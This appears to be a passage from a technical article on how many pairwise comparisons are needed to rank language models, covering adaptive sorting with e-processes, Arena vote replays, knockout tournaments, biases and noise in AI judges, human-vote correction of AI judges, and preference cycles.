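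Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, repeat each comparison within the sort instead. Their procedure for two systems stops as soon as one is clearly ahead, or after

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

comparisons, when it picks whichever has more wins. Here ε is the tolerance. If it is one percentage point and the error rate is 5%, the limit is about 18,400. A pair 100 rating points apart typically stops after some 360.

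A knockout tournament with this procedure finds a system within ε of the best. Each round eliminates half the systems, so later rounds have fewer matches and can use more comparisons in each match. The total number of comparisons is at most of order (K/ε²) ln(1/δ). This bound grows in proportion to K, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The constant is large, though. With 16 nearly equal systems and the same tolerance and error rate, the first round alone allows up to 515,000 comparisons for each of its eight matches, or 4.1 million in total. A pooled round robin that picks the system with the highest score would need about 280,000. The tournament is attractive only if most matches are lopsided enough to stop early.

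To rank all K systems, Falahatgar and colleagues first rank a random sample of them to use as markers. They place each remaining system between two markers with a binary search that can backtrack after a mistake, then sort the systems within each interval. This takes on the order of K ln K (ln ln K)³/ε² comparisons at an error rate of 1/K, close to the lower bound of K ln K/ε². The resulting order may still reverse pairs whose gap is below ε.

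Both guarantees rest on strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a later result on what happens without the triangle inequality. The best system could then always beat the worst while every other pair was exactly even. Finding that one lopsided pair can require checking nearly all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so every method for a full order needs on the order of K² comparisons. Finding a near-best system still takes relatively few comparisons. The method keeps one system as champion, compares it with a random challenger until the better of the two is clear, and repeats with the winner.

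### Two fields of ten systems

In the first field, the leader is 5 points ahead of one rival and 100 points ahead of the other eight systems. To confirm that the leader is the best, a direct comparison with the rival takes about 38,000 judgments for 80% power at a 5% error rate, and one with each of the others takes 100, for a total of about 39,000. Tripling the count for the eight easy pairs would leave hardly any of them unresolved and add only 1,600 judgments.

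A pooled round robin needs about 7,600 comparisons for each of its 45 pairs, or about 340,000 in total, to measure the gap between the top two systems as precisely as comparing them directly would. That is nearly nine times as many comparisons. In general, the ratio for K systems is K − 1, so with a hundred systems it would be 99.

The figure of 39,000 comparisons applies only if one already knows which two systems to compare. Otherwise, one can begin with a small round robin of 100 comparisons per pair. After these 4,500 comparisons, a 100-point lead is more than six standard errors, so one can safely drop the eight weaker systems. Adding the 38,000 direct comparisons between the top two brings the total to about 42,000, an eighth of the full round robin.

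Not knowing the size of the gap between the top two systems adds more comparisons than not knowing which systems they are. An e-process that averages five stakes, one of them near the ideal 1.4%, could need about 51,000 comparisons on average for the final pair, which would bring the total to about 56,000.

Once only two contenders remain, an algorithm should also compare them directly with each other. Heckel and colleagues' method would soon drop the eight weaker systems but would keep comparing the top two with random opponents. An ordinary test of the difference between their win rates would then need about 130,000 comparisons, because each comparison usually gives information about only one of them and the errors in both win rates add up. With the narrower intervals from the simulations, set for a 5% error rate, the algorithm would need about 320,000, which is hardly better than the round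 robin.

In the second field, neighbouring systems are 5 points apart, and the aim is to find the full order of all ten with at most a 5% chance of any mistake. If we divide the permitted error among the nine neighbouring pairs as before, each pair needs about 31,000 direct comparisons, so comparing only neighbours takes about 280,000 in total. A pooled round robin takes about the same total, with about 6,200 comparisons for each of its 45 pairs.

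The two totals match because the round robin has five times as many pairs, but pooling cuts the comparisons needed for each pair to a fifth. Comparing only neighbours also requires knowing the order in advance, so choosing pairs adaptively saves no comparisons here.

Stopping early can still save comparisons. Suppose we knew which systems were neighbours in the ranking and that every gap was at least 5 points. Wald's sequential test would settle each pair as soon as one system was 180 wins ahead, after about 12,400 comparisons on average. The nine pairs would take about 111,000 comparisons in total, 60% fewer than if the number per pair were fixed in advance.

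## How much do adaptive methods save on real language-model data?

In experiments with real language-model data, adaptive methods have saved from 5% to more than 90% of the comparisons or their cost, depending on the goal and the baseline. Nearly all of these experiments are simulations or replays, in which an algorithm draws on stored votes instead of asking people for new ones.

### Arena's sampling rule of 2024

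The rule that LMSYS published for Chatbot Arena, which favours the pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most with one more vote, shows a pair with probability proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and σ is the estimated noise in its results. If one pair has 100 votes and an equally noisy pair has 400, the rule picks the pair with 100 votes about eight times as often.

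To test the rule, LMSYS fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 real votes and drew artificial votes from the fitted model.

| Goal | Votes with random pairs | Votes with the rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probabilities to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Scores to a precision of 0.3 (52 rating points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The saving on scores is small because a score already combines a model's results against all its opponents, so it matters less which pair gets the next vote. The rule is also designed to estimate win probabilities precisely rather than to find the correct order, so it keeps collecting votes on pairs whose order is no longer in doubt, though somewhat fewer if one model nearly always wins. A precision of 52 points is also far too coarse for the top of a leaderboard, where leads are often below ten points.

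### Sorting models with an e-process for each pair

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues go much further by adapting the pairs, the prompts and the error rate for each pair together. An ordinary sorting algorithm, either quicksort or merge sort, selects two models to compare. An e-process then collects comparisons of them until one gambler's capital reaches the threshold. The sorting algorithm uses the winner to choose the next pair, and it never selects the same pair twice.

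For each pair of models, a language model reads the available prompts and up to ten earlier results, and predicts which prompts will best separate the two. The ideal rule favours prompts on which the apparent leader is likely to win. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts, on which judges prefer A with probability 0.9 and 0.6, the rule would use the 0.9 prompt 58% of the time instead of 50%. To keep the bet fair, the e-process multiplies the capital by 0.86 when the 0.9 prompt is used and by 1.20 when the other is used. With this correction, bad predictions slow the test down but don't raise its error rate.

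Even perfect predictions save only about 9% of the comparisons in this example, because they make the logarithm of the capital grow just 10% faster. For two closely matched models, the formulas imply that growth speeds up by a factor of about 1 + 4V, where V is the variance of the win probability across prompts. V cannot exceed one quarter, so choosing prompts can at most halve the number of comparisons. In simulations with known win probabilities, the method saved about 27% of the comparisons, and more when the gap between the models was small.

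The third adaptation allows a higher error rate for pairs that need more comparisons to settle. After 20 pilot comparisons, the method estimates the pair's gap and how fast evidence will accumulate. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 5 and 10 percentage points and share a total error rate of 5%. Splitting that rate equally requires about 920 comparisons, while allowing 4% for the closer pair and 1% for the other requires about 870. The method also allows a higher error rate for nearly equal systems because reversing them does less harm to the ranking.

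### Results on stored comparisons

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed stored comparisons from three datasets. They ranked 46 models from a release of 140,000 Arena votes, 19 from a smaller set of Arena votes called PPE, and 17 from UltraFeedback, whose preferences are synthetic. They judged each ranking by its agreement with the data, which is the share of comparisons that the higher-ranked model won in each pair, averaged over all pairs. The table gives this agreement, with the share of the stored comparisons that each method used in brackets.

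| Method | Arena data | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, error rates vary by pair | 61.0% (9.7%) | 59.3% (21.8%) | 74.7% (6.8%) |
| Merge sort, error rates vary by pair | 60.1% (9.7%) | 58.3% (21.7%) | 74.5% (7.6%) |
| Quicksort, 5% error rate per pair | 61.9% (15.0%) | 58.4% (29.7%) | 74.9% (11.5%) |
| Heckel and colleagues' algorithm | 59.8% (72.9%) | 57.4% (51.8%) | 65.4% (64.8%) |
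| Bradley-Terry fit to everything | 62.6% (100%) | 59.8% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) |

A random order scores about 50%, and no order of the Arena models could score above 63.7%. By this measure, the sorting methods came close to the full Bradley-Terry fit with 7 to 22% of the data.

Much of the saving comes from sorting. The 46 Arena models form 1,035 pairs, but merge sort needs at most 213 of them. If every pair had the same number of stored comparisons, using every comparison for 213 pairs would take 21% of the data, even without early stopping.

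The choice of prompts contributes less. In tests on single pairs, prompts chosen by the language model needed fewer comparisons than random prompts in 57% of trials on both sets of Arena votes and 59% on UltraFeedback. The standard error for the larger Arena set is seven percentage points, so that result could easily be chance. Favouring prompts with the most uncertain outcome did worse than choosing at random, as did favouring prompts on which the two answers differed most in wording.

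The error rates also affect how much the prompts help. This table shows the share of the data that quicksort used in each combination.

| Error rates | Prompts | Arena data | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every pair | Random | 15.6% | 28.4% | 14.5% |
| 5% for every pair | Chosen | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Varying by pair | Random | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Varying by pair | Chosen | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
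| Same for every pair, at the varying method's average | Chosen | 11.1% | 22.3% | 11.9% |

On the Arena data, replacing a constant 5% error rate with varying rates cut the share from 15.0% to 9.7%. Most of that drop came from accepting more errors, since a constant rate equal to the average of the varying rates cut the share to 11.1%. On UltraFeedback, the whole gain came from distributing the errors well.

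Choosing prompts this way with the language model cost about $70 for a ranking of the Arena models and saved some 3,200 human judgments, or about two cents per judgment saved. A smaller open model performed about as well.

### How good is the resulting order?

Agreement with the data is weak evidence that each model has its correct rank. Suppose the best of 46 models wins 52% of its comparisons with the second best. Swapping them lowers average agreement over the 1,035 pairs by only 0.004 percentage points, which would not show in the table. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used this measure because the data contain cycles of preferences, so no single order fits every pair.

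They also compared the method's ranking of the top ten models in each dataset with the best of all 3,628,800 possible orders. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.91 for the Arena data and UltraFeedback, which corresponds to two reversed pairs out of 45. For PPE it was 0.51, or 11 reversed pairs. PPE has only about 78 comparisons per pair, and even with the full data, just 22 of the 45 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. The poor match may therefore be due to the data rather than the method, but such data can't show that the method works either.

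The error rates in these experiments were also much too high for a reliable full ranking. The theory bounds the chance of any wrong verdict by the sum of the error rates for all pairs the sorting algorithm might request. To keep that sum at 5% for 1,035 pairs, the average rate must be about 0.005%. The constant versions allowed 5% per pair, and the varying versions allowed up to 99%. At 99% the threshold is 1.01, so the first small gain in either gambler's capital can end the test.

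This makes the comparison with Heckel and colleagues' algorithm uneven. Their algorithm is designed to control the error rate of the whole result, and it saves least when it must fully rank closely spaced systems. A test against SERPANT, the method of Gu and colleagues, has a similar flaw. SERPANT settled none of the Arena pairs with as many comparisons as quicksort used, but those roughly 9,100 comparisons come to only about nine for each of the 1,035 pairs. Nine straight wins can multiply a gambler's capital by at most 512, and SERPANT's threshold for 46 models is 41,400.

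The experiments also lack the most informative alternative, a Bradley-Terry fit to a random tenth of the votes. With nine comparisons per pair, this fit would estimate the gap between two models with a standard error of about 24 points. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the resulting ranking would reach about 62.3% agreement, which is only about 0.3 percentage points below the fit to all the votes and higher than the adaptive method's 61.0%. For the other two datasets, the same calculation gives results within about 0.2 percentage points of the adaptive method's. As with repeated Quicksort, keeping only the winners discards indirect evidence that the fit uses. So using a tenth of a large dataset doesn't by itself show that the adaptive method saves anything over a good fixed design.

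### Finding the best model at the lowest cost

Choosing comparisons adaptively saves more when the goal is only to find the winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for the Condorcet winner and, because some models cost more to run than others, tries to spend as little as possible on generating answers.

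An algorithm can rule out a system by showing that it loses to any one opponent, even if that opponent isn't the best system. Suppose system 1 beats system 2 with probability 0.63 and system 3 with probability 0.65, and system 2 beats system 3 with probability 0.60. Comparing systems 1 and 3 gives 2.3 times as much evidence against system 3 as comparing systems 2 and 3. But if an answer from system 1 costs four units and answers from the others cost one, the comparison with system 1 costs 2.5 times as much. The algorithm therefore uses system 2 to rule out system 3 and makes 63% of its comparisons between those two, whereas an algorithm that ignored costs would never compare them.

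The algorithm uses the results so far to keep estimating how best to divide comparisons among the pairs, then picks the pair furthest below its share. It also never lets a pair go too long without being compared. Gharat and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons it needs approaches the lowest possible as the error rate goes to zero.

They tested it on win probabilities from four Arena leaderboards, including one with eight image generators and one with five text models. With a strict error limit of one in ten billion, the average saving over other methods was as follows.

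| Task | Saving over the same algorithm without costs | Saving over equal spending on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 3.8% | over 90% |
| Text | 5.7% | 71% |
| Vision | 2.4% | 79% |
| Search | 5.9% | over 90% |

Equal spending used the same stopping rule, so the last column shows only the effect of choosing pairs well. Allowing for different prices added little, and for images and vision the gain could be due to chance. A simpler stopping rule, based on a separate confidence interval for each pair, saved more than allowing for prices did, cutting the average cost by a further 40% for text and 45% for vision.

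These large savings apply when there are few models and an algorithm can quickly stop testing the weak ones. The simulations also drew every result independently from fixed win probabilities, so comparisons never ran out and the judges never changed.

### A knockout tournament for every prompt

Many automatic benchmarks compare each model's answers with those of one reference model. *Arena-Lite*, by Son, Oh and colleagues, replaces this with a knockout tournament on every prompt. The first round pairs the models at random, an AI judge picks the better answer in each match, and the winners meet in the next round. A Bradley-Terry fit then combines the match results from all the prompts.

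With 19 models and 500 prompts, the tournaments take 9,000 comparisons and the reference method takes 9,500, a saving of only 5%. But every tournament match is between two of the models being ranked, so each model takes part in nearly twice as many comparisons on average. Better models get more matches because they reach later rounds.

Son and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the 19 models matched Arena's own, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

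| Judge | Prompts | Reference model | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.592 | 0.552 |

With GPT-4o as the judge and 500 prompts, tournaments did only slightly better than the reference. A typical model was about 1.3 places from its Arena rank with tournaments and 1.5 with the reference. Doubling the prompts from 250 to 500 also made little difference with this judge. The remaining disagreement with Arena therefore probably comes mostly from differences between the AI judge and Arena's voters, which more comparisons would not remove.

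Tournaments can also distort the scores. The Bradley-Terry fit treats matches on different prompts as equivalent, but each model has only one stored answer per prompt. When a weak model reaches a late round, it is usually because its answer to that prompt was unusually good. Its matches against strong models then come from its best prompts, which makes the gap in strength look smaller than it is.

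### What stored votes cannot test

A replay can only use existing comparisons. When a close pair runs out of stored votes, the experiment has to end, while a live leaderboard could keep collecting them. The reported percentage also depends on how many votes were stored. If the Arena release had held twice as many votes for each pair, the same 9,100 comparisons would have been about 5% of the data instead of 10%.

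Choosing prompts is also easier in a replay, because the language model picks from prompts that people have already typed and voted on for that pair of models. On Arena, visitors bring their own prompts, so the site can choose only the models. An evaluator who wants to choose both models and prompts needs a bank of prompts and judges willing to assess answers to questions they didn't ask.

Stored votes come from one set of users, whom LMSYS expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. A live site's users and prompts change during the ranking, and a change in the prompt mix can reverse the order of two models. A sorting algorithm that decided the order of two models in an unusual week could therefore get it wrong, and it would never recheck. Random pairing spreads each pair's votes over many weeks, so a temporary change affects the result less.

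A new model starts with no votes, whereas the 46 models in the Arena replay were chosen so that every pair already had some. Inserting a new model into a sorted list of 46 takes at most six matches, but one wrong verdict early can put it far from its proper place. Son and colleagues tried a similar search and found it less reliable than comparing the new model with the leader on every prompt. Some existing models may also have been retired, in which case nobody can add to their old results.

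In a replay, the algorithm receives each verdict immediately, but on a busy site hundreds of people may be reading answers at the same moment. The sorting method used about 40 comparisons per pair on the Arena data, so a site with 100 open comparisons of one pair would have sent out more than twice as many as it needed before the first vote came back. Working on several pairs at once reduces this waste, but the algorithm must then choose pairs without the latest results. Delays can also bias an early decision, because votes on short, easy prompts tend to arrive first and some visitors with long answers to read may leave without voting.

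Live experiments avoid some of these limits. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) had 51 people type prompts and judge the answers as they appeared, without knowing which models or selection method they were using. One method adapted its pairs to the person's choices, comments and budget, while the other imitated Arena's pairing. Participants rated the adaptive method's final choice as comparable or better in quality, and it cost less. But the study aimed to find a suitable model for one person in a short session, so it doesn't show how well adaptive pairing would rank models for a changing public over several months.

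## How do noisy and biased judges change the count?

A ten-point lead takes about 9,500 direct comparisons to confirm, provided each verdict reflects what the leaderboard is meant to measure. But judges misread answers, click the wrong button or lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. An AI model often stands in for the people whose preferences matter. More comparisons can make up for the mistakes only if they are random.

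### Random mistakes

Suppose a reference verdict, such as an expert's, favours system A with probability 1/2 + g. A judge reverses that verdict with probability q, whichever system it favours. The judge then picks A either by agreeing with a verdict for A or by reversing one for B, which happens with probability

(1/2 + g)(1 − q) + (1/2 − g)q = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)g

The mistakes shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2q. Because the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the gap, it is multiplied by

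1/(1 − 2q)²

| Judge agrees with the reference | Comparisons multiplied by | Comparisons for a ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9,500 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 14,800 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 26,300 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 59,200 |
| 60% | 25 | 237,000 |
| 55% | 100 | 947,000 |

Small improvements in agreement help most when the judge is poor. Raising agreement from 60% to 70% cuts the number of comparisons needed by three-quarters, while raising it from 90% to 100% cuts it by about a third.

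Random mistakes don't change the order of the systems, because they shrink every win rate's distance from 50% by the same proportion. But they do distort the rating scale. If a judge errs in 20% of comparisons, a 10-point lead looks like 6 points and a 400-point lead looks like 187, because no system can win more than 80% of its comparisons. Scores from judges with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

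Taking the majority verdict of three judges usually wastes judgments. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. That lowers the multiplier from 6.3 to 3.1, but each comparison now uses three judgments, or 9.3 for every one that a perfect judge would need. Giving each judge a different prompt requires only 6.3, so it is better unless prompts are scarce.

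### How good are AI judges on hard questions?

Judging research proposals is a demanding test because nobody can look up which of two is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then checked how often AI models agreed with the researchers about which of two proposals was better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

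By the formula, Fable 5 would need 25 times as many comparisons as a judge who always matched the researchers' labels, and another researcher would need 3.4 times as many. If two systems for writing proposals were ten points apart by those labels, confirming the gap would take 237,000 verdicts from Fable 5 or 32,500 from researchers.

The labels also contain mistakes, which makes both factors look larger than they are. If each label is as accurate as the researcher who checks it, and their mistakes are independent, then 77% agreement means that each is correct 87% of the time, and Fable 5 is correct 64% of the time. The factors then fall to about 13.5 for Fable 5 and 1.9 for a researcher. Their ratio stays the same, so it takes about seven verdicts from Fable 5 to provide as much information as one from a researcher.

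These figures are rough because they come from only 92 pairs. Fable 5's score has a margin of about ten percentage points, so its true agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the multiplier could be as low as 6 or have no upper limit. A judge who guessed would match at least 55 of the 92 labels in about 4% of runs, and the best score among several models is probably partly luck. Telling a judge with 60% agreement from a guesser with 80% power takes about 196 labelled pairs, and a judge with 55% agreement takes 784.

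The estimate for people also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues kept. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. It rose to 68% for revised scores in which the researchers reported strong confidence, and to 77% for pairs whose scores also differed by at least two points out of five. In the formula, these rates give multipliers of 278, 7.7 and 3.4. Some of the improvement came from discussion, which caught cases where a researcher had misread a proposal. But dropping uncertain judgments also leaves easier pairs, so the multiplier of 3.4 is too optimistic for proposals in general.

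### Judges at or below chance

Other leading models did worse than Fable 5 on these proposals. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, and almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested were within two standard deviations of chance.

A judge at chance has q = 1/2, so 1 − 2q is zero and the measured gap disappears. Even a million of its verdicts on two unequal systems would look like coin tosses. Below chance, 1 − 2q is negative, so the weaker system appears to lead. If a judge agrees with the reference 45% of the time, A's ten-point lead is measured as a one-point lead for B. With 947,000 comparisons, an ordinary test would show B to be significantly better in about 80% of runs.

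A judge that scores slightly below half on 92 pairs may only be guessing, because a guesser usually gets between 37 and 55 correct. Reversing the judge's verdicts would help only if it were reliably wrong, and 92 pairs are too few to establish that.

### When mistakes depend on the pair

The formula assumes that a judge is equally likely to err on every pair and every prompt, which is true of few judges. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A leaderboard always compares answers to the same prompt, so the 69% is a poor guide to how a model would judge them.

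A judge's mistakes matter much more on prompts where one system has an advantage than on prompts where the two answers are about equally good, since the latter contribute almost nothing to the gap between the systems. Suppose half the prompts are hard mathematics, on which experts prefer A 70% of the time, and half are simple writing tasks, on which they prefer A 40% of the time. A's true win probability is 55%. An AI judge that always matches the experts on writing but guesses on mathematics agrees with them 75% of the time overall. The formula predicts that A will win 52.5% of this judge's comparisons. A actually wins 45%, so the judge ranks the systems in the wrong order, and more comparisons only make that order look more certain.

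An overall agreement figure can't show whether a judge will rank two systems correctly. That requires measuring the judge's mistakes separately for each kind of prompt and each pair of systems.

### Repeated judgments are worth less than new ones

Ten people who judge the same two answers react to the same strengths and flaws, so their verdicts carry less information than ten verdicts on different prompts. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on one prompt. If a single verdict has variance σ², the average of m verdicts has variance

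σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

With independent verdicts it would be σ²/m. A total of n verdicts, m on each prompt, is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size.

If judges prefer A with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.6 on the other half, as in the earlier example, verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.12. If ten people judge each of 1,000 prompts, their 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 4,800 independent ones. Adding more people per prompt can't raise that number above 1,000/0.12, or about 8,300. An AI judge usually gives the same verdict when it sees the same answers again. With a correlation of 0.9, ten runs on each prompt are equivalent to only about 1,100 independent verdicts.

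Repeated judgments of the same prompt can still save money when prompts or answers are expensive. If a new prompt and its two answers cost C times as much as one judgment, the most economical number of judgments per prompt is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). With C = 4 and a correlation ρ of 0.12, that is about five.

Verdicts by the same judge are also correlated, because each judge has particular tastes. The effective-sample-size formula applies too, with m now the number of verdicts per judge. A correlation as small as 0.02 means that a system's win probability varies between judges with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If 20 such judges give 500 verdicts each, the 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to only about 910 independent ones. Verdicts from a single judge are never equivalent to more than 50, however many the judge gives. Fifty independent verdicts have an 80% chance of detecting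 a lead only if it is at least about 145 rating points. An evaluation that uses a single AI model as its judge has this problem, unless it is meant to measure that model's own preferences.

Researchers' scores also become correlated when they discuss a proposal, so Baig and colleagues compared each label with the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances in the benchmark so that a few proposals would not dominate it.

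### A fixed bias limits the smallest gap

If a judge's taste consistently reduces the better system's lead over its rival by ten rating points, the number of comparisons needed depends on the lead that remains.

| True lead | Lead the judge reports | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 600 |
| 20 | 10 | 9,500 |
| 15 | 5 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 5 | −5 | 38,000, but they confirm the wrong system |

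An evaluator who knows the size and direction of a judge's bias can subtract it. Usually the evaluator knows, at best, only a limit on the bias, such as ten points in either direction. An observed lead must then exceed ten points to count as evidence of a real lead. Because the bias may also have reduced the observed lead by ten points, only a true lead above 20 points is certain to exceed that threshold, even with unlimited comparisons.

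Researchers have measured three biases in AI judges especially often: favoring an answer for its position, for its length, or for coming from the judge's own model family.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. In another 30% it chose whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. An early version of Claude chose the first answer regardless of order in 75% of cases. These figures don't describe current judges, because the models are long out of date and the similarity of the answers made the choice unusually hard.

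Randomising the order in which a judge sees two answers turns position bias into noise. If order decides 35% of verdicts, those verdicts become random, the measured gap between the systems shrinks to 65% of its true size, and the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 2.4. Another option is to show every pair in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as ties. This takes 1.5 times as many prompts as an unbiased judge would need, but 3.1 times as many judgments, because each pair is judged twice. Random order is better when judging is the main expense, and showing both orders is better when prompts are scarce.

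Son and colleagues alternated the order of the answers in their tournaments with real AI judges. They also simulated judges with accuracies from 60% to 90%, but their formula does not model random mistakes correctly. It calculates the chance that a judge picks the first system by multiplying that system's true win probability by the judge's accuracy. For two equal systems and 60% accuracy, the result is 30%, but a judge who made random mistakes would still pick the first system 50% of the time. If the second system wins all the remaining comparisons, the formula describes a judge with a strong position bias, so the simulation is weak evidence about how random mistakes affect a ranking.

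Randomising the order of the answers doesn't help with length bias, because an answer's length is the same in either position. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 model's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be brief or thorough, a difference of about 310 rating points. A statistical correction for length reduced the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, or about 70 points. Some of this difference may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The 2026 test on recorded speech described earlier is cleaner, because adding silence to a clip doesn't change what the speaker says. A preference of 0.069 for the padded clip is equivalent to a penalty of about 450 points.

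A judge's bias towards its own family is harder to isolate, because a model may really write better answers than its rivals. Zheng and colleagues compared AI verdicts with human ones and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. An early version of Claude gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher, and GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They had too little data to conclude that the bias was real. But even a rise in win rate from 50% to 55% would add 35 points to a model's rating, far more than the leads at the top of Arena.

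### Correcting an AI judge with human votes

An evaluator can remove biases that nobody has identified by having people judge a random sample of the comparisons. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combine a small set of comparisons that both people and an AI model have judged with a large set that only the AI has judged. For each system they estimate the human win rate against a random opponent, which is its Borda score, as

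human win rate in the small set + λ × (AI win rate in the large set − AI win rate in the small set)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Any constant bias in the AI's verdicts affects both AI win rates equally, so it cancels out. The remaining difference between them shows whether the small set happened to contain prompts that were unusually favourable to the system, and the estimate adjusts for that.

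Suppose system A wins 52% of 500 human votes. The AI judge picks A in 57% of the same 500 comparisons and in 58% of 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 53%. If people and the AI disagree on a fifth of the shared comparisons, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, only slightly below the 2.2 from the human votes alone. Setting λ to 0.57, the best weight for this level of disagreement, gives an estimate of 52.6% and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. At that weight, the AI's judgments improve precision as much as about 260 more human votes would.

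Chatzi and colleagues give each system a range of possible ranks, as Arena does. They build a joint confidence region for all the win rates and place one system above another only if every point in the region puts them in that order. With enough human votes, every range contains its system's true rank with a chosen joint probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds however well or badly the AI agrees with people, but only if the human-judged comparisons come from the same mix as the rest, so letting people skip the hard prompts would undermine it.

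They tested the method on 12 models, using human votes from Chatbot Arena and verdicts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time drawing 96 comparisons for each of the 66 pairs of models. The ranges based on an AI judge alone were often inconsistent with human preferences, and the corrected ranges were more likely to contain the human ranking.

However, the joint region requires more comparisons than testing each pair of systems individually. With 12 systems at 95% confidence, two win rates must differ by 4.6 standard errors before the joint region separates them. Testing the 66 pairs individually, with the error rate divided equally among them, requires a difference of only 3.4 standard errors and so about half as many comparisons. With 427 models, the thresholds are about 22 and 5 standard errors, and the joint region needs about 19 times as many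 comparisons as individual tests.

AI judgments can reduce the number of human votes needed to compare two systems. If the systems are nearly equal and the AI judge's verdicts are about evenly split between them, the correlation between its verdicts and human ones is 1 − 2q, where q here is the share of comparisons on which they disagree. With unlimited AI judgments, given the best weight, the share of human votes saved is the square of this correlation, (1 − 2q)².

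| AI judge agrees with people | Human votes saved | Human votes still needed for a ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 9,100 |
| 77% | 29% | 6,700 |
| 80% | 36% | 6,100 |
| 90% | 64% | 3,400 |
| 95% | 81% | 1,800 |

An AI judge that agrees with people 80% of the time would need only 26,300 verdicts and no human votes if its mistakes were known to be random. If this isn't known, the ranking still requires 6,100 human votes. To halve the number of human votes, the AI has to agree with people about 85% of the time.

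In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a related bound for tests that have correct answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the number of true labels needed.

Suppose a judge and a model are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no test, with independent mistakes, and the judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees. Each disagreement is then equally likely to be the judge's mistake or the model's, so only a true label can show which one is wrong. The best correction for the judge's mistakes saves 39% of the true labels otherwise needed, or 49% if both are right 99% of the time.

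The bound applies most directly to the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments than the bound allows.

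## What if preferences run in circles, or the order depends on who is compared with whom?

Majority preferences don't always put systems in a single order, although most of the calculations so far assume that a true order exists and that enough comparisons will reveal it. Suppose a site receives three equally common kinds of prompt. From best to worst, judges rank the systems A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on letters, and C, A, B on history. A then beats B on coding and history, B beats C on coding and letters, and C beats A on letters and history. Every judge is consistent on each kind of prompt, but the majority preferences form a cycle, and each of these wins has a probability of 67%. If a fourth kind of prompt, on which judges choose at random, makes up 40% of the total, the win probabilities fall to 60% and the cycle remains.

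### Real cycles and chance cycles

A cycle in the results can also be an accident. Three equally good systems form a cycle in a quarter of all runs. Three systems spaced ten rating points apart have a clear order, but with 100 comparisons per pair their results still form a cycle about 21% of the time. With 10,000 per pair this almost never happens. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that when evenly spaced systems follow the Bradley-Terry model, chance cycles come almost entirely from close neighbours. The number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to the number of systems K, while the number of all triples grows with K³. A cycle among widely separated systems is therefore much harder to dismiss as noise.

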